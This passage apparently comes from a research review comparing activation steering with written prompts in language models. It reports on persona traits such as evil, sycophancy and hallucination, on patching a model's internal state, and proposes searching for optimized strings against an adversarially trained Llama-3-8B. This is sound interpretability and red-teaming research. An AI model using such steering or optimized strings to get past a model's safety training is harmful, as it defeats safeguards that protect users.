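| *AxBench* concepts, Gemma-2-9B | 1.075 | 0.322 | 1.120 |
| Persona traits, Llama-3.2-3B | 91.5 | 28.9 | 92.5 |
| Persona traits, Llama-3.1-8B | 95.7 | 30.2 | 96.4 |
| Persona traits, Qwen2.5-7B | 71.6 | 34.8 | 83.9 |

The persona scores are averages over three traits (evil, sycophantic and hallucinating), taken at the same level of coherence for each method. The imitation beat the prompt only narrowly on most rows. On Gemma-2-2B, it included the concept more often but answered the instruction less well. The imitation can outdo the prompt it learned from because it was trained only on successful replies.

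On a test of formatting instructions, the same version of steering did worse than written prompts on all four models, by between 6 and 24 percentage points. Some of these instructions contain a detail, such as the number of sections, that a single vector for each type of instruction can't specify. But adding a simpler, single-layer version of the steering to the written prompt worked better than the prompt alone on all four models. On Phi-3-mini, a small model from Microsoft, the share of instructions followed rose from 72.5% to 89.8%. So the written prompt had not reached the limit of what the model could do, though a better prompt might have made the same gain.

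Heyman and Vandeputte also measured how closely steering reproduces a prompt's internal effect, with the error

length of (prompt's change − steering's change) / length of (prompt's change).

An error of 0 means a perfect copy, and an unsteered model has an error of 1. On Llama-3.2-3B with a sycophancy prompt, the imitation's error from layer 10 onward was lower than the error between two prompts that ask for the same trait in different words.

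Mishra and colleagues give no such baseline for their distances. Examples left activations far from the steered ones, but two ordinary prompts with the same effect might have been just as far apart.

If a steered state lies this close to a prompted one, then some prompt produces a state equally close to the steered one. This partly answers the question about near matches that Mishra and colleagues left for later work, but only for steering trained to resemble a prompt. Ordinary vectors added at one layer had an error above 1 at that layer, meaning they left the activations further from the prompted ones than no steering did. The error fell below 1 in later layers, which suggests that the rest of the network partly corrected the difference.

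### Whether steering recreates a state the model uses

A steering vector can produce the right answer by setting an internal variable that the model computes with, or merely by pushing the model toward the right word. Shih and colleagues looked for a way to distinguish the two cases.

They began with a case in which they could check the variable directly. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on a puzzle in which the model reads a series of moves and writes down the current position after each one. Part of the position is a hidden bit that depends on the order of the moves. At one written token, they changed the activation to represent the opposite bit and left the visible text unchanged. If the model computes from the activation, it should apply the next move to the altered position.

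It did so in 80% of cases in one version of the puzzle and 91% in another, compared with about 2% after random changes to the activation. When the experimenters altered the next move, the answer changed to fit, because the edit had replaced a value that the model went on to use.

A conventional steering vector for the first version of the puzzle affected the model's output much as the edit did, producing the intended next position in 64.3% of new cases. But it changed the activation differently. It was about twice as long as the edit, and at most 13.4% of its squared length lay in the part of the activation where the model stored the position.

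Shih and colleagues ran another test on the past-tense and Spanish-translation tasks, in which only unnaturally long steering vectors had worked. They took the activation that the model produced after correct examples and transplanted it into a run with shuffled examples, at the final token of one layer. If steering works by recreating this activation, the real one should work at least as well as the steering vector. The transplanted activation gave less than 2% of the improvement that came from transplanting the activations at that layer and every later one, while the steering vectors gave 54% and 82%.

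In another test, the experimenters kept the task the same but changed which label stood for which answer. The unsteered models followed the new labels, while part of the steering effect stayed attached to the old ones. In these cases, the vector seems to have favoured particular words as well as, or instead of, a general idea of the correct answer.

For the one task and layer that Shih and colleagues selected in each model, the results support Mishra and colleagues' view that steering can work through states the model wouldn't reach by itself. They don't show a behaviour that prompts can't produce, because steering was used to imitate what the model does when prompted with correct examples.

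The failed transplant also shows the risk of comparing states at only one token of one layer. A prompt's influence is spread over many tokens and layers, so a single activation can carry almost none of it, and a test that finds no match at that point may have missed most of what the prompt did.

### The missing comparison with searched strings

In all of these trait comparisons, a person or a language model wrote the prompts. Bas and Novak filled in a template, Wu and colleagues had a model write an instruction, and Heyman and Vandeputte used prepared instructions. None ran a gradient-guided search for a string that produces the trait. Zhu and Zhu also call prompting a strong baseline, based on such comparisons.

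Written prompts give only a lower bound on what prompts can do, because the best prompt may not have been tested. Where a written prompt beats a steering vector, as on most *AxBench* concepts, prompts can control the model at least as well as that vector. The vector's lead of more than 60 points on hallucination could mean that steering can produce behavior that prompts can't, or only that a one-sentence role is a poor way to ask a model to make things up.

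A search for prompts would not necessarily do better, since the one Hu and colleagues ran failed to find a simple instruction. Searches also tend to produce gibberish strings, which might elicit the trait but make the answer worse, as strong steering does. Nobody has scored optimized strings for relevance and coherence on a range of traits.

Akar's thesis comes closest to a direct comparison because Akar searched for strings that imitate particular steering vectors. However, its clearest successes were in getting the model to answer in German, which a plain request can do. Targets for which a plain request fails, such as the adversarially trained Llama-3-8B, are more informative. An experimenter could use half of the 572 requests to search for one string and compute one vector, then have a content grader score both on the other half.

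The *AxBench* format would suit the other traits because it already tests one fixed intervention on several instructions. But it limits replies to 128 tokens and conversations to one turn, so testing whether an optimized string's effect lasts as long as a steering vector's would require longer replies and conversations.
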